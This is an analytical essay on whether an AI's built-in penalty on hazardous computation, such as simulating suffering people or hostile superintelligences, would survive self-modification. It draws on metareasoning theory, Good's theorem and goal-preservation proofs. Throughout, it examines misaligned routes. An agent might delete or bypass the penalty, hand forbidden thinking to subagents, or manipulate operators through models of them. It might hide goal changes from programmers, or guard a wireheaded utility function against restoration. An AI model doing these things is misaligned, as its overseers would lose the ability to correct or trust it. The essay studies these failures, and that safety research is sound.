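# Reflective stability of a built-in penalty on dangerous reasoning

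## Why an agent might be built to avoid some thoughts

Some designs for advanced AI agents discourage lines of reasoning that the builders judge could do harm merely by taking place. If such an agent later became able to rewrite its own code or design its successor, would it keep this restraint?

A *hazardous computation* is a computation that may cause serious harm by running, whatever anyone does with its output. A *hazard penalty* is a built-in weight against hazardous computations, which the agent adds to ordinary considerations such as time and energy when it decides what to think about. To apply the penalty, the agent needs a *hazard detector*, a test that labels a proposed computation hazardous or safe before the agent runs it. Most arguments about such restraints are informal and appear in essays, wiki pages and comment threads. Researchers have developed some mathematics about agents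 that modify themselves, but they did so to study other properties, and nobody appears to have published a theorem specifically about a hazard penalty.

### How a computation can do harm

Altair's *Computation Hazards* (2012) collected several ideas from the forum LessWrong about how a large amount of computation might itself cause great harm. Software usually does damage through its output, when a person acts on a wrong answer or a machine carries out a bad instruction. In the paper's leading example, a program has to predict what people will do, and it models them so closely that the models can suffer. Millions of these models suffer for a while and vanish when the program finishes its prediction.

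Altair described two ways for a computation to end up running a dangerous algorithm. It might run so many algorithms that it hits a dangerous one by chance. The extreme case is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of inference that tests every possible program as a hypothesis about the data. Or the task itself might lead towards dangerous algorithms, as when someone asks a predictor what a particular engineer will do if offered a contract, and the easiest way to find out is to simulate the engineer.

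One commenter challenged the idea that an agent might stumble on a dangerous algorithm by chance. The commenter pointed out that the computation needed to run every program up to a given size grows so fast that no physical computer would get past the very smallest programs, and doubted that anything so small could be sentient for long enough to matter. Altair conceded that the case was unrealistic and mostly of philosophical interest. The objection doesn't affect the engineer example, which doesn't depend on luck.

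Another commenter objected that the concept combines two different sorts of harm. Simulated people are harmed inside the computation, whereas a self-improving agent that arises during a search does harm by acting on the hardware or the outside world, which is a more familiar sort of accident. Altair admitted worrying that "computation hazard" might not be a natural category. The objection seems right, and it matters for the design of a penalty because the two sorts of harm rest on different premises. Some commenters held, for instance, that every simulated person already exists as a mathematical object, so running the program only reveals suffering that exists anyway. If they are right, the case for penalising simulated suffering fails, but there is still a case for penalising simulated hostile agents, because such an agent can affect our world only if somebody runs it. One of the commenters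 who took the mathematical view said much the same.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name *mindcrime* for moral harm that occurs within an AI's own processing. The fullest list of ways it could happen is in Arbital's *Mindcrime*. Arbital was an online encyclopedia for which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote much of the material on AI. The most obvious route is through models of humans, which an AI could need even in ordinary tasks. Working out what the instructions on a toaster oven mean, for example, involves modelling another mind to a small degree. An AI might also model alien civilisations in enough detail to include conscious aliens. One of its subsystems, even a memory allocator, might work best as a complete self-aware agent.

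The remaining route is the AI's models of itself. An agent weighing possible rewrites of its own code may run and then erase many candidate versions, and some of those could be conscious even if the agent is not. So the process of deciding whether to keep its hazard penalty could itself be hazardous.

How likely this is depends on unsettled questions about consciousness and on what efficient prediction looks like. A capable AI might work with probabilities over a person's features and never compute any one person in full. Yudkowsky grants this but argues that such a blurred model may still contain enough person-like computation to count. He also notes that the number of models could exceed the number of people alive, since an agent may consider many possibilities for each person. This is why people who take mindcrime seriously tend to treat it as a potential disaster of historic size, even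 at modest probabilities.

Another danger is modelling powerful and hostile minds. An AI might start thinking about distant superintelligences by wondering why we see no sign of aliens, or whether its own world is a simulation. To predict what such a mind would do, the AI may have to run something that thinks in the same way. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* describes several bad outcomes. The simulated mind might escape its simulation. The AI might conclude that it is probably in a simulation itself, and start acting to suit whoever runs it. Or it might work out that the modelled superintelligence will do something terrible unless the AI changes its own goals and hides the change from its programmers, and give in to this blackmail. No known task for a limited AI requires thinking about such minds, so the page proposes that the first advanced AI should not think about aliens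 at all.

One commenter found this worry "really unconcerning", arguing that by the time an AI has that much computing power to spare, it will be reasoning about how to reason, and what matters most is that it judges its own robustness correctly. The reply was that the worry applies to an AI whose preferences limit it to a fraction of what it could do, and which contains a smaller mind without those limits. That narrows the worry considerably, but the narrower version is the relevant one because a deliberately limited AI is also the kind most likely to have a hazard penalty.

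A third concern is that an AI could use models of its own operators to manipulate them. Such modelling fits the definition of a hazardous computation only loosely, because a detailed model of an operator harms nobody while it runs, unless the model is itself a person. The danger comes when the AI uses the model to work out what mistakes the operator makes and which loopholes the operator will miss. One reason to restrain the modelling as well as the manipulation comes from Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), who argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* that the two are very close together in the space of possible designs, so an ordinary bug could turn one into the other.

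Kumar and Garrabrant's second argument is about audits. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city. If it has no model of human approval, human reviewers' approval is fair evidence that the plan is good. If it does model the reviewers, their approval no longer distinguishes a good plan from one that merely appeals to them. This argument seems more robust than the first, since it doesn't depend on a bug or hostile intent. Kumar and Garrabrant also cite mindcrime and unexpected agents as reasons for caution, though they think human modelling raises the risk of unexpected agents only slightly.

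### An AI that does not model minds

Yudkowsky (2015) uses the general term *epistemic exclusion* for a limit that keeps an AI from modelling some part of reality, or confines it to a restricted class of models even where other models would predict better. Ideally the AI would also not want to model the excluded part. A hazard penalty is one possible way to create such an exclusion. It penalizes the unwanted modelling and relies on the agent to choose to avoid it.

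The best-developed example is the "behaviorist genie". A genie is an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user, and Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes one that models minds only through a small approved class of models. It compares this AI to the psychologists of B. F. Skinner's school, who avoided discussing what goes on inside people's heads. The design is attractive because a single restriction could help prevent mindcrime, manipulation of the programmers, the modeling of hostile superintelligences and, to a lesser degree, runaway self-improvement. The AI could still be extremely good with materials and machines, which might be enough for very important work.

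Yudkowsky saw two broad ways to build such an agent. In the more cautious version, the AI runs a known algorithm and does not improve itself, and human monitors approve each new subject before the AI may model it. The monitors must be very vigilant, especially if the AI tries to open a new human-modelling topic every second. The main problem for lasting restraint here is that the AI might set up models of humans outside itself.

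The more ambitious version may rewrite itself, and it has to notice for itself when an ordinary modelling problem is turning into a problem about minds. For this Yudkowsky drew up a list of things one might need:

- a "nonperson predicate", meaning a test that answers either "definitely not a person" or "don't know" and never clears an actual person, which is general enough to screen every hypothesis the AI might consider, has no loopholes and still lets enough through for the AI to function;
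- a predicate of the same sort for every self-modification and subprogram the AI might adopt;
- a class of human models known to be safe, with a reliable way to tell whenever the AI is modelling a human, even indirectly;
- a way to detect and stop any modelling of distant civilisations;
- a reflectively stable way to support any of these.

The first four items describe hazard detectors and the safe models to use instead, and each is a very hard research problem. The last is a different kind of problem because it requires an agent that leaves the other items in place even when it could remove them. Without such an agent, even a perfect detector would protect people only as long as the agent chose to keep it.

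In December 2015 Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to build an epistemic exclusion in any reflectively stable way. He expected simple attempts to fail because facts are so entangled. For example, it would be hard to keep a good predictor ignorant of what is in one basement, or a good mathematician ignorant of whether 333 is prime.

Apparently no one has proposed a construction since, but Yudkowsky returned to the idea in a work of fiction. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* he announced that he was drawing up a list of design principles for a limited AI, and a reader reposted the result as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. One principle, again called behaviorism, is that the system shall not model other minds in accurate detail. The reasons are familiar: hostile minds might think up thoughts designed to break the system, information might leak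 out of the sandbox, and the sandbox might contain children. The list doesn't explain how to build such a system, and it includes a neighbouring principle partly in case the attempt at behaviorism fails.

A later forum post, *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, is pessimistic about stability. It imagines a limited superintelligence, slightly smarter than its makers, which notices that it cannot think properly about distant superintelligences. The block looks like a sensible precaution by well-meaning humans, but a hostile superintelligence that had already tampered with the AI would also have good reason to install it and pose as those humans. The AI cannot rule this out without thinking about the forbidden subject, and its loyalty to its real makers obliges it to find out, so it removes the block. The post concludes that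 exclusions are likely to be "metastable", meaning that they hold until something disturbs them.

This is one imagined scenario, as the post concedes. The block in it is also separate from the AI's preferences, so nothing the AI values gives it a reason to keep the block. An agent that disvalued the forbidden thinking for its own sake would have at least some reason to keep it. Still, the scenario describes a plausible failure in which the agent deletes the restraint out of good motives, and anyone proposing a stable exclusion would need an answer to it.

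Work on existing systems offers little help so far. Perhaps the closest existing work to an epistemic exclusion is the attempt to limit situational awareness, a model's ability to access and use information about itself or the setting in which it operates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that leading models are starting to show this ability reliably in experiments, and that research on whether developers can prevent it is still at an early stage. Prevention should be easier in these models than in an agent that chooses its own successors, which they do not yet do.

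Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted that the idea was worth much attention. In a comment on the behaviorist genie, he wrote that it would be shocking if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He thought they would probably do so only if every reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed and the world, or whoever was in charge of it, had become very well coordinated. He also thought the restriction would help too little, because he found it hard to picture a stage at which people can more or less control an AI but get into trouble if it starts thinking about people. He argued that such a fault would be a sign of something deeply wrong, which would sooner or later cause trouble in some other way.

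Kumar and Garrabrant want more research on AI without human models, but they give considerable support to the objection that a ban on modelling minds would make an AI less useful. They acknowledge that it is hard to specify a useful task without reference to what humans want, that even abstract puzzles carry traces of the people who set them, and that modelling humans may be the best way to perform well. They also say that an AI trained on human text and video is much more likely to acquire models of humans than one trained in an artificial world, and developers of today's leading systems have relied heavily on human text. The objection looks strong against a general ban on modelling minds, but it is much weaker against a narrow penalty, such as one on simulations detailed enough to suffer or on models of distant superintelligences, because avoiding those might sacrifice little useful work.

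The point about helping too little is harder to assess. In the comments on mindcrime, Christiano suggested instead giving the AI preferences about its own reasoning, so that it avoids thinking in ways its overseers would dislike. He thought even a primitive grasp of their views would rule out the worst offences, and the AI could ask in doubtful cases. Yudkowsky replied that this was circular, since the AI might have to simulate people to learn which of its thoughts simulate people. Who is right depends on how much an AI can understand about humans before its models of them become dangerous, and neither had evidence on that. If Christiano is right, a separate hazard penalty is mostly redundant in an AI that shares our concerns. The penalty matters more in an AI that does not share them, but such an AI also has less reason to keep it.

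### What it would mean to keep the penalty

An agent self-modifies when it changes its own code. A *successor* is a later version of the agent, produced by self-modification or built by the agent as its replacement. A *subagent* is a separate agent or program that the original agent builds or uses while continuing to exist. The difference matters because a penalty could pass intact to every successor and still fail to prevent the forbidden thinking if each successor delegated it to a subagent.

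There are two standards for judging whether a feature of an agent will last. The feature is *reflectively consistent* if the agent would approve of a successor that shares it, and *reflectively stable* if the agent would build only successors that share it. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a fixed threshold.

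Suppose a satisficer with a threshold of 80 on a 100-point scale of expected utility is considering what to build as its successor. Another satisficer with the same threshold would bring an expected utility of 85, so the agent would approve it, which makes the agent reflectively consistent. But the agent would also approve a maximizer, which always picks the plan with the highest expected utility and would bring 97. Satisficing is therefore not reflectively stable, because the rule allows a successor that thinks differently as long as the expected results are good enough. The agent may turn into a maximizer at the first opportunity or go many generations without doing so, depending on which plans it happens to consider.

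An agent that values only paperclips ordinarily builds only successors that also value paperclips, because any other successor would make fewer of them. Its goal is therefore reflectively stable. Stability means only that a feature lasts, so a dangerous feature can be stable as easily as a useful one.

Reflective consistency would give little assurance that a hazard penalty will last. An agent might be equally willing to build a successor with the penalty or one without it, just as a satisficer is willing to build a maximizer. Builders who want the penalty to last need reflective stability, which must extend to subagents. They would also like the agent to be corrigible, meaning disposed to accept correction, so that they could fix a faulty penalty.

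An agent that can freely redesign itself might keep the penalty unchanged and pass it to each successor. It might delete the penalty or revise it, perhaps by reducing it or changing which thoughts count as hazardous. It might also leave the penalty in place and avoid triggering it, either by reaching the same conclusions through steps the detector doesn't flag or by delegating the thinking to a subagent that has no penalty.

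## How the penalty enters the decision to think

A hazard penalty takes effect when an agent decides whether to keep thinking. Researchers call this *metareasoning*, or reasoning about which reasoning to do. Real agents have to ration their thinking because choosing an action takes computation, which takes time. Russell and Subramanian (1995) pointed out that, for this reason, no agent in a nontrivial environment can take the best action at every instant, as a perfectly rational agent would.

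In 1968, Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed rationing thinking by its expected benefit. Good wanted to use it to control search in chess. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a general theory in work that included *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), and applied it to a program that played Othello.

### The value of a computation

At any moment the agent has a default action, the one that looks best so far. It can take that action now or run another computation that might change its mind. Schut and Wooldridge (2002), in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, illustrate Russell and Wefald's theory with a chief executive who must settle on an unpopular policy, such as closing factories, and could first run a simulation that takes a week. The simulation is worth running if the improvement it can be expected to make in the final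 choice outweighs the loss from waiting. In general:

value of a computation = expected value of the best action after it − expected value of the action now preferred − cost of running it

The agent runs whichever computation has the highest value, and repeats this until no computation has a positive value. Then it acts.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, put the theory on a firmer mathematical footing. Write μᵢ for the expected utility of action i given the results so far, and c for the cost of a computation. If the agent can run only one more computation, its value is

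E[maxᵢ μᵢ after the result] − maxᵢ μᵢ now − c

Looking only one step ahead can undervalue thinking, because it may take several computations to change the agent's mind. Hay and colleagues proved that the optimal policy computes whenever the one-step rule does, but that the one-step rule may stop too soon.

Suppose an agent is choosing between two contracts for its user. The safe contract is worth 50. The risky one is worth 70 if an engineer at the other firm accepts a tight deadline and 20 if the engineer refuses. The agent thinks these are equally likely, so the risky contract has an expected value of 45 and the agent prefers the safe one. But it could first simulate the engineer to find out which would happen. Half the time it would learn that the engineer accepts, choose the risky contract and get 70. The other half it would choose the safe contract and get 50. The average is 60, which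 is 10 more than it would get by choosing now. If running the simulation uses resources worth 1, its net value is 10 − 1 = +9, and the agent should run it.

Now suppose there is a probability of 0.02 that the simulation is detailed enough to be a person who suffers, and that the builders put this harm at 1,000 on the same scale. The hazard penalty subtracts the probability times the harm:

10 − 1 − (0.02 × 1,000) = 10 − 1 − 20 = −11

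The agent doesn't run the simulation and signs the safe contract. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that a finite penalty discourages dangerous thinking without forbidding it. The same agent would run the simulation if the gain were above 21 or the hazard probability were below 0.009.

A longer series of computations would not be worthwhile here either, even though the one-step rule tends to stop too soon. Hay and colleagues proved that the expected number of computations under the optimal policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Perfect information means knowing exactly what each action is worth, and in the example its value is 10. If every available computation costs 21, including the hazard, the expected number is below one half. A policy that starts computing runs at least one computation, so the optimal policy never starts.

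### What the usual theory leaves out

The hazard term is an addition to the theory of rational metareasoning. Liu's *Rational Metareasoning* (1999), which summarizes a chapter from Russell and Wefald's book, notes that the utility of a state depends only on the world outside the agent's own reasoning. Schut and Wooldridge explain that a computation changes only the agent's internal state, so it affects the outcome only by causing delay and by changing what the agent does next. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explicitly assumes that computations have no external effects, so each one only lowers utility until the agent acts.

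This simplification is sensible for a program that plays Othello, but it fits less well when thinking involves tools. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), which applies the framework to AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, points out that a tool may return information and carry out actions in the same step. Those side effects still occur outside the agent's reasoning, so an ordinary utility function can account for them. To account for a hazardous computation, the agent's builders have to either make the utility function cover events inside the reasoning or add a separate penalty to the procedure that selects computations.

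### When information is worth having

Good proved in 1967 that an agent that maximises expected utility never lowers its expected utility by making a free observation before it chooses, and raises it if the observation has some chance of changing the choice for the better. This theorem seems to leave little room for a hazard penalty. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

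The proof is short. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reduces it to a comparison between two orders of operation. An agent that chooses now must pick one act and live with it under every possible result. An agent that observes first can pick the best act for each result. Let g(k, j) be the probability of result k multiplied by the expected utility of act j given that result. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

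In the contract example, the safe contract contributes 25 under each answer, while the risky one contributes 35 if the engineer accepts and 10 if the engineer refuses. Choosing the larger figure for each answer gives 35 + 25 = 60, compared with at most 50 from choosing a single contract for both.

Good had observations in mind, but Skyrms extends the result to cases where the agent merely thinks about a subject and receives no new data. The agent has only to regard the coming change in its beliefs as genuine learning, which implies that its present probabilities equal the average of those it expects to end up with. The theorem therefore bears on computations as well as experiments. It rests on several assumptions:

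- **The information is free.** Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, stress that this excludes anything the agent itself considers a cost, including time and lost opportunities.
- **Getting the information leaves the decision as it was.** Skyrms illustrates a failure with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Costello is sure that it is dry, having lit it a little earlier to check.
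- **The agent will use the information properly.** It must be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to insert a worm into the prisoner's brain that will make the prisoner believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows.
- **Expected utility takes a suitable form.** Good worked in a theory that separates acts from states of the world. The theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which values an act partly as evidence about how things already stand.

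A computation that creates a suffering person breaks these assumptions if the agent cares about the suffering. One can describe the suffering as a cost, so that the information isn't free, or as a change in the world that makes the outcome 1,000 worse whichever contract the agent signs. The philosopher Wheeler favours the first kind of description, and holds that all apparent exceptions to Good's theorem involve a hidden cost of learning. On either description, the theorem gives the agent no reason to run the simulation.

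The simulated engineer suffers even if the agent deletes the output unread, so the harm also differs from the usual examples of unwelcome knowledge. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader who looks up the villain of a crime novel spoils the pleasure of reading it. That damage comes from knowing the answer, and a reader who forgot it could still enjoy the book.

But suppose the agent's utility function doesn't count the suffering. The agent would then value the simulation at +9, as useful research that takes little compute, and a penalty that prevented it would lose the agent those 9 points. If running a computation used no resources, Good's theorem would apply, provided its other assumptions held. The penalty could then never raise the agent's expected utility, and would lower it whenever it blocked an informative computation.

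Hostile minds are a partial exception. Even an agent indifferent to suffering may expect that simulating a hostile superintelligence would corrupt its beliefs or change its goals. Like the captor's worm, this would violate the assumption that the agent will use the information properly, so the agent has its own reason to avoid the simulation. That reason is only as strong as the agent's belief in the danger, but an agent's existing goals should still support a penalty on simulating hostile minds more than one on simulating suffering.

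### Three forms of the penalty

Builders could place the penalty in the agent's selection procedure or in its utility function, and the arithmetic above doesn't settle which.

In the *rule form*, the penalty is part of the procedure that selects computations, not the utility function. The agent subtracts 20 when it considers the simulation, but the 20 doesn't represent a loss of anything it values. In the *own-computation form*, the utility function penalizes hazardous computations run by the agent itself or its later versions. In the *any-computation form*, the utility function penalizes them no matter who runs them or where.

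| Form | Value used to decide whether to simulate | Value according to the utility function | Expected harm counted if a stranger runs the same simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | −11 | +9 | 0 |
| Own-computation | −11 | −11 | 0 |
| Any-computation | −11 | −11 | 20 |

All three agents decline the simulation, so an observer couldn't tell them apart from this decision alone. In the rule form, though, the value that governs the agent's thinking differs by 20 from the value it assigns to the result. This difference matters once the agent can change its own selection procedure.

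The forms of the penalty that use the utility function need no special rule for thinking. Russell and Wefald treated computations as actions to be chosen by their expected utility. If the utility function counts the harm, the value of a computation therefore already includes the hazard term. The builders must not subtract it again in the selection procedure, because that would count the harm twice.

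These two forms also need definitions that the rule form does not. For the own-computation form, the builders have to specify which programs count as later versions of the agent. The any-computation form covers every computer in the world, so it gives the agent a reason to give up as many as 20 points to stop the stranger's simulation. Builders probably would not want that, since such an agent might interfere with other people's machines.

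### Recognising a hazard before running it

All of this assumes that the hazard detector can put a figure such as 0.02 on the hazard, which it must do before the agent runs the computation. *Computation Hazards* points out that practical approximations to Solomonoff induction would have to determine in advance which of their hypotheses are dangerous.

For simulated people, the main proposal is the nonperson predicate, the test that may answer "don't know" but must never clear an actual person. Yudkowsky pointed out in *Nonperson Predicates* that building such a test doesn't require a full theory of consciousness, because the builders only need to know when a process is definitely not conscious. An agent could have several such tests and run a computation once any of them cleared it. Yudkowsky hoped that a quick test would clear the great majority of models, leaving the subtler tests for models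 of actual people.

He admitted that he had only trivial tests of this kind. Arbital's *Nonperson predicate* gives the example of a test that classifies rocks as nonpersons and everything else as possible people. It never classifies a person as a nonperson, but no one could build a working AI using only the things it classifies as nonpersons.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested a refinement, which he accepted. If a hypothesis describes a person, the agent would have to avoid simulating it, but could still reason about it abstractly as long as that reasoning also passed the test.

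A detector can err by flagging a harmless computation (a false alarm) or by letting a hazardous one through (a false clearance). In the example, the agent loses 9 from a false alarm, which is the net benefit of the simulation, and 991 from a false clearance, which is the harm of 1,000 minus that benefit. The agent therefore does better to give up 110 harmless simulations than to run one that contains a suffering person. That explains why Yudkowsky tolerated any number of false alarms and no false clearances, but the tolerance for false alarms has a limit, because an agent that refuses nearly everything is useless.

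Clearing whole classes of programs in advance would save effort, but Arbital notes that builders can't permanently clear any class that is Turing-complete, meaning that it includes every possible program. Even simulations of gravity in a solar system might not qualify for clearance, if an enormous arrangement of orbiting bodies could act as a computer that runs a person. Builders would have to restrict the class, perhaps by limiting the size of the system, or have the agent test each case separately.

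Testing whether a program is conscious may itself be dangerous. If the agent runs the program and asks it, any harm has already begun. A commenter on Arbital observed that subtler analysis has the same problem, because a detector complex enough to recognise persons might create a person while examining a program, even if the program would have been harmless to run. The agent would want to check the detector before using it, but that check is another computation that needs its own check.

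Ordinary metareasoning has a similar regress, since deciding what to think about also takes thought. Russell and Wefald handled this with rough approximations, such as judging each computation as if the agent would act immediately afterwards. A poor approximation in that setting wastes some effort, but when some reasoning is dangerous, a single bad step in the regress might cause the harm the detector was meant to prevent.

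The regress would end if people could establish in advance that some detector is safe to run on every input. A very simple test might qualify, such as one that checks only how much memory and time a program may use and clears programs too small to contain any mind. This test is small enough to pass itself, but it would clear few of the programs a capable agent needs. More discriminating tests would clear more, but they are harder to certify as safe.

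In the example, suppose a test lowers the agent's utility by 1 and reveals for certain whether the simulation is hazardous. With probability 0.98 the simulation is safe, and the agent runs it for a benefit of 9. Otherwise the agent refuses and gets no benefit. The test has an expected value of 0.98 × 9 − 1 = 7.82, whereas without it the agent would refuse outright and get zero. If the test might also do harm of 1,000, it is worth running only if the probability of that harm is below about 0.008.

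### Whether an agent can learn what to avoid

Leaving this problem to the AI raises Yudkowsky's circularity objection again. In an example from Arbital, people ask an AI to predict what they would conclude about personhood after a thousand years of thought. The AI may well simulate people to answer, and only someone who already had the answer could make the request safely.

Christiano didn't think the problem was circular. In the comments on Arbital's page about mindcrime, he asked Yudkowsky to imagine the first AI that could predict Yudkowsky's answers to questions of the form "Might X constitute mindcrime?" Its predictions would only have to be good enough to clear most useful computations and flag all the bad ones. Christiano asked whether that AI would do serious moral harm. If not, the agent could learn to recognise hazards before it did any such harm.

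Yudkowsky thought the task needed nearly all the abilities of a fully aligned AI. He said that an attempt to learn it by brute force from examples might easily involve simulating trillions of models of him.

Christiano also argued that an AI can consider why it is running a computation, and that if the purpose is to predict what a person will do, that is already a warning sign. He added that the AI can avoid doubtful cases as well as ask people about them, as long as it can do so without sacrificing too much. Yudkowsky replied that an AI might have many of his explanations in English and still be unable to apply them to computer programs. He wanted to know which abilities the AI would acquire, and in what order, so that it understood people well enough to detect the harm before it had done a lot of it.

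Christiano's argument about purpose seems right for a case like the contract. The agent wants to simulate the engineer because it wants to predict a person, and a crude test could flag that purpose without any theory of consciousness. But checking the agent's purpose would not catch a physics simulation or a memory allocator that happens to contain a mind, or help an agent that has to model people decide how much detail is too much. In those cases, Yudkowsky's circle is a real problem. The dispute therefore depends largely on how much useful work an agent could do while refusing every doubtful case, which neither of them estimated.

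### A penalty with no limit

Builders who find the harm intolerable might want to make the penalty infinite, so that no gain could outweigh it. Any computation with a nonzero probability of causing the harm would then have an infinite expected penalty, and an agent that is never completely certain of anything never assigns a probability of exactly zero. One commenter on Arbital suspected that any sufficiently large computation, even the multiplication of two enormous numbers, would accidentally create sentient life. If an agent gives this idea even a tiny probability, an infinite penalty rules out the multiplication.

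A large finite penalty can have the same effect. Suppose the agent gives every computation at least a one-in-a-million chance of being hazardous, and the builders set the penalty for a hazardous computation at a billion. Each computation then carries an expected penalty of at least 1,000. The bound that Hay and colleagues proved assumes that every computation reduces utility by the same amount, but the reasoning still works if the amounts vary above some minimum. If perfect information is worth 10, the expected number of computations is at most 0.01, so the agent does no thinking and can't even test which computations are safe.

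An agent paralysed in this way stops thinking but still acts, because in the theory an agent with no worthwhile computation left takes its default action. This is harmless in the contract example, where the default is the safe contract, but an agent in charge of a power station would act on its first impression of every emergency.

If the harm is infinite, the two forms that use the utility function have a further problem. Whatever the agent does, even if it stops computing now, there is some chance that one of its later versions will run a hazardous computation or, in the any-computation form, that somebody else will. Every option therefore has an expected utility of minus infinity, so the agent has no basis for preferring one to another. The rule form avoids this problem because the penalty is not part of the comparison between actions.

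Another commenter on Arbital worried about the opposite failure, in which an AI keeps refining its idea of sentience forever for fear of creating a mind by accident. This normally wouldn't happen if each test slightly reduced the agent's utility. However large the harm, the agent can always refuse the simulation and lose only 9, so even perfect knowledge of the hazard is worth less than 9. If each test reduces utility by 1, the agent should expect to run fewer than nine tests. Endless checking is a danger mainly when testing doesn't reduce utility or when the agent can't do its job without the doubtful computation.

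Builders can prevent paralysis by keeping the harm moderate, but then the agent will run a hazardous computation whenever the expected gain is large enough. They can instead have the agent assign a hazard probability of exactly zero to anything the detector clears, however large the harm. The agent can then think freely within the cleared set, but it ignores whatever risk remains there. If it runs a billion cleared computations and each has one chance in a hundred million of being hazardous, it will run about ten hazardous ones without a penalty for any of them.

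## Whether self-modification would remove the penalty

Suppose an agent with a built-in penalty becomes able to edit its own code. The usual reason to expect the penalty to survive is a general argument about goals. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any efficient agent would adopt certain subgoals, whatever its main goal was. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists four of them, none of which has to be programmed in: becoming more efficient, protecting the goal from change, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. An agent protects its goal because it is more likely to achieve the goal if its later versions work towards it too.

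Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he expects that he would murder people if he took it, and he now regards murder as bad. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* applies the same reasoning to the paperclip agent. In both cases the agent judges the change by the preferences it has beforehand, so it doesn't matter that Gandhi would be content with the killings afterwards.

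An agent may want to keep its preferences but, as Arbital points out, understand itself too poorly to tell which rewrites would preserve them. It would then need to become better at modifying itself, or be cautious enough to leave its code alone.

The argument shows that an agent would keep a hazard penalty only if the agent's utility function counts the harm. Gandhi refuses the pill because he cares about the victims. If he did not care about them and avoided murder only out of an inconvenient habit, he would welcome a pill that cured the habit.

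### What deletion is worth to the agent

In the contract example, simulating the engineer is worth +9 before subtracting the expected harm of 20, and −11 after. Suppose the agent would lose 5 by removing the penalty from its code.

In the rule form, where the penalty is only in the procedure that selects computations, the agent loses 9 every time the rule stops it from running such a simulation. If it expects this to happen n times, deleting the rule is worth 9n − 5, which is already positive when n is 1 and reaches 895 when n is 100. The agent's utility function doesn't count the suffering, so nothing in it offsets this gain.

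In the own-computation and any-computation forms, the utility function counts the suffering, so the agent would have to change that function to delete the penalty. Its later version would then run the simulation, which scores −11 under the present function. The edit itself subtracts another 5, so with one expected occasion, deletion is worth −11 − 5 = −16. The agent would refuse even if the edit subtracted nothing. An own-computation agent might still have a reason to hand the simulation to a subagent.

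Builders might keep the penalty as a rule and add a second rule that penalises edits to the first. This could stop the agent from making the edit directly. But the agent would still gain 9 on each occasion from any other change that left it without the first rule, and its utility function gives it no reason to value the second rule either.

An agent may also lose a penalty that it has no reason to delete. Arbital's *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* recommends aiming, for most safety measures, for an AI that leaves them alone, because one that is enthusiastic about them in the right way is harder to build. The page makes an exception for measures that consist of code inside an AI that rewrites itself or builds subagents. An off-switch on a wall stays in place if nobody touches it, but an AI that is indifferent to a safety measure in its own code would tend to leave it out of the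 next version.

The rule form is even weaker than the arithmetic suggests, because an agent can drop a rule that never gets in its way. Suppose the agent expects never to meet a hazardous computation. It would gain nothing by deleting the rule, so it would not give up 5 units to make the edit. But if it were writing a new version of itself from scratch, and including the rule meant giving up 1 unit, it would leave the rule out.

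### What the theorems cover

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) put the goal-preservation argument into mathematical form in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, each action the agent takes both does something in the world and sets the policy or utility function the agent will have at the next step. The agent can make any such change, but whether it wants to depends on how it values its options.

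Let h be the history so far, and h′ the history after the agent's next action and observation. Let uₜ be the present utility function and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later utility count for less. V stands for the value of everything that follows. Everitt and colleagues compare agents that value an action in different ways:

- A hedonistic agent uses E[uₜ₊₁(h′) + γV(h′)], where V also depends on later utility functions. It judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then.
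- An ignorant agent uses E[uₜ(h′) + γVₜ(h′; π)]. It judges the future by its present utility function, but predicts its future actions from its present policy π, as if it could not change.
- A realistic agent uses E[uₜ(h′) + γVₜ(h′; πₜ₊₁)]. It judges the future by its present utility function and predicts its future actions from πₜ₊₁, the policy it is about to adopt.

Everitt and colleagues proved that it is optimal for a hedonistic agent to give itself a utility function that always returns the maximum. In their example, a chess program uses a bug in its text interface to change its own utility function. The program then no longer needs to win and only has to prevent anyone from restoring the old function. An ignorant agent assigns the same value to every self-modification, so it may turn itself into something that performs badly without expecting any loss.

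For a realistic agent whose initial policy π₁ is optimal, they proved that every later policy πₜ satisfies

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

where Q₁ is the value of an action according to the original utility function. By the agent's original standards, then, its later versions act as well as the original would have acted in their place.

The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent's current policy is optimal, and the agent considers adopting another that would act worse after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, switching would lower its expected utility, so it wouldn't switch. Bill Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for agents that modify themselves only when they expect a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues dropped that condition, so their theorem also covers agents that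 choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

One can apply these theorems to an agent whose utility function includes the harm, though they are not about hazard penalties. A hedonistic agent would be willing to drop the hazard term, because its modified self would value the simulation at +9. An ignorant agent expects to keep refusing the simulation however it changes its code, so it might delete the term by accident. A realistic agent would make sure that its later versions also refused.

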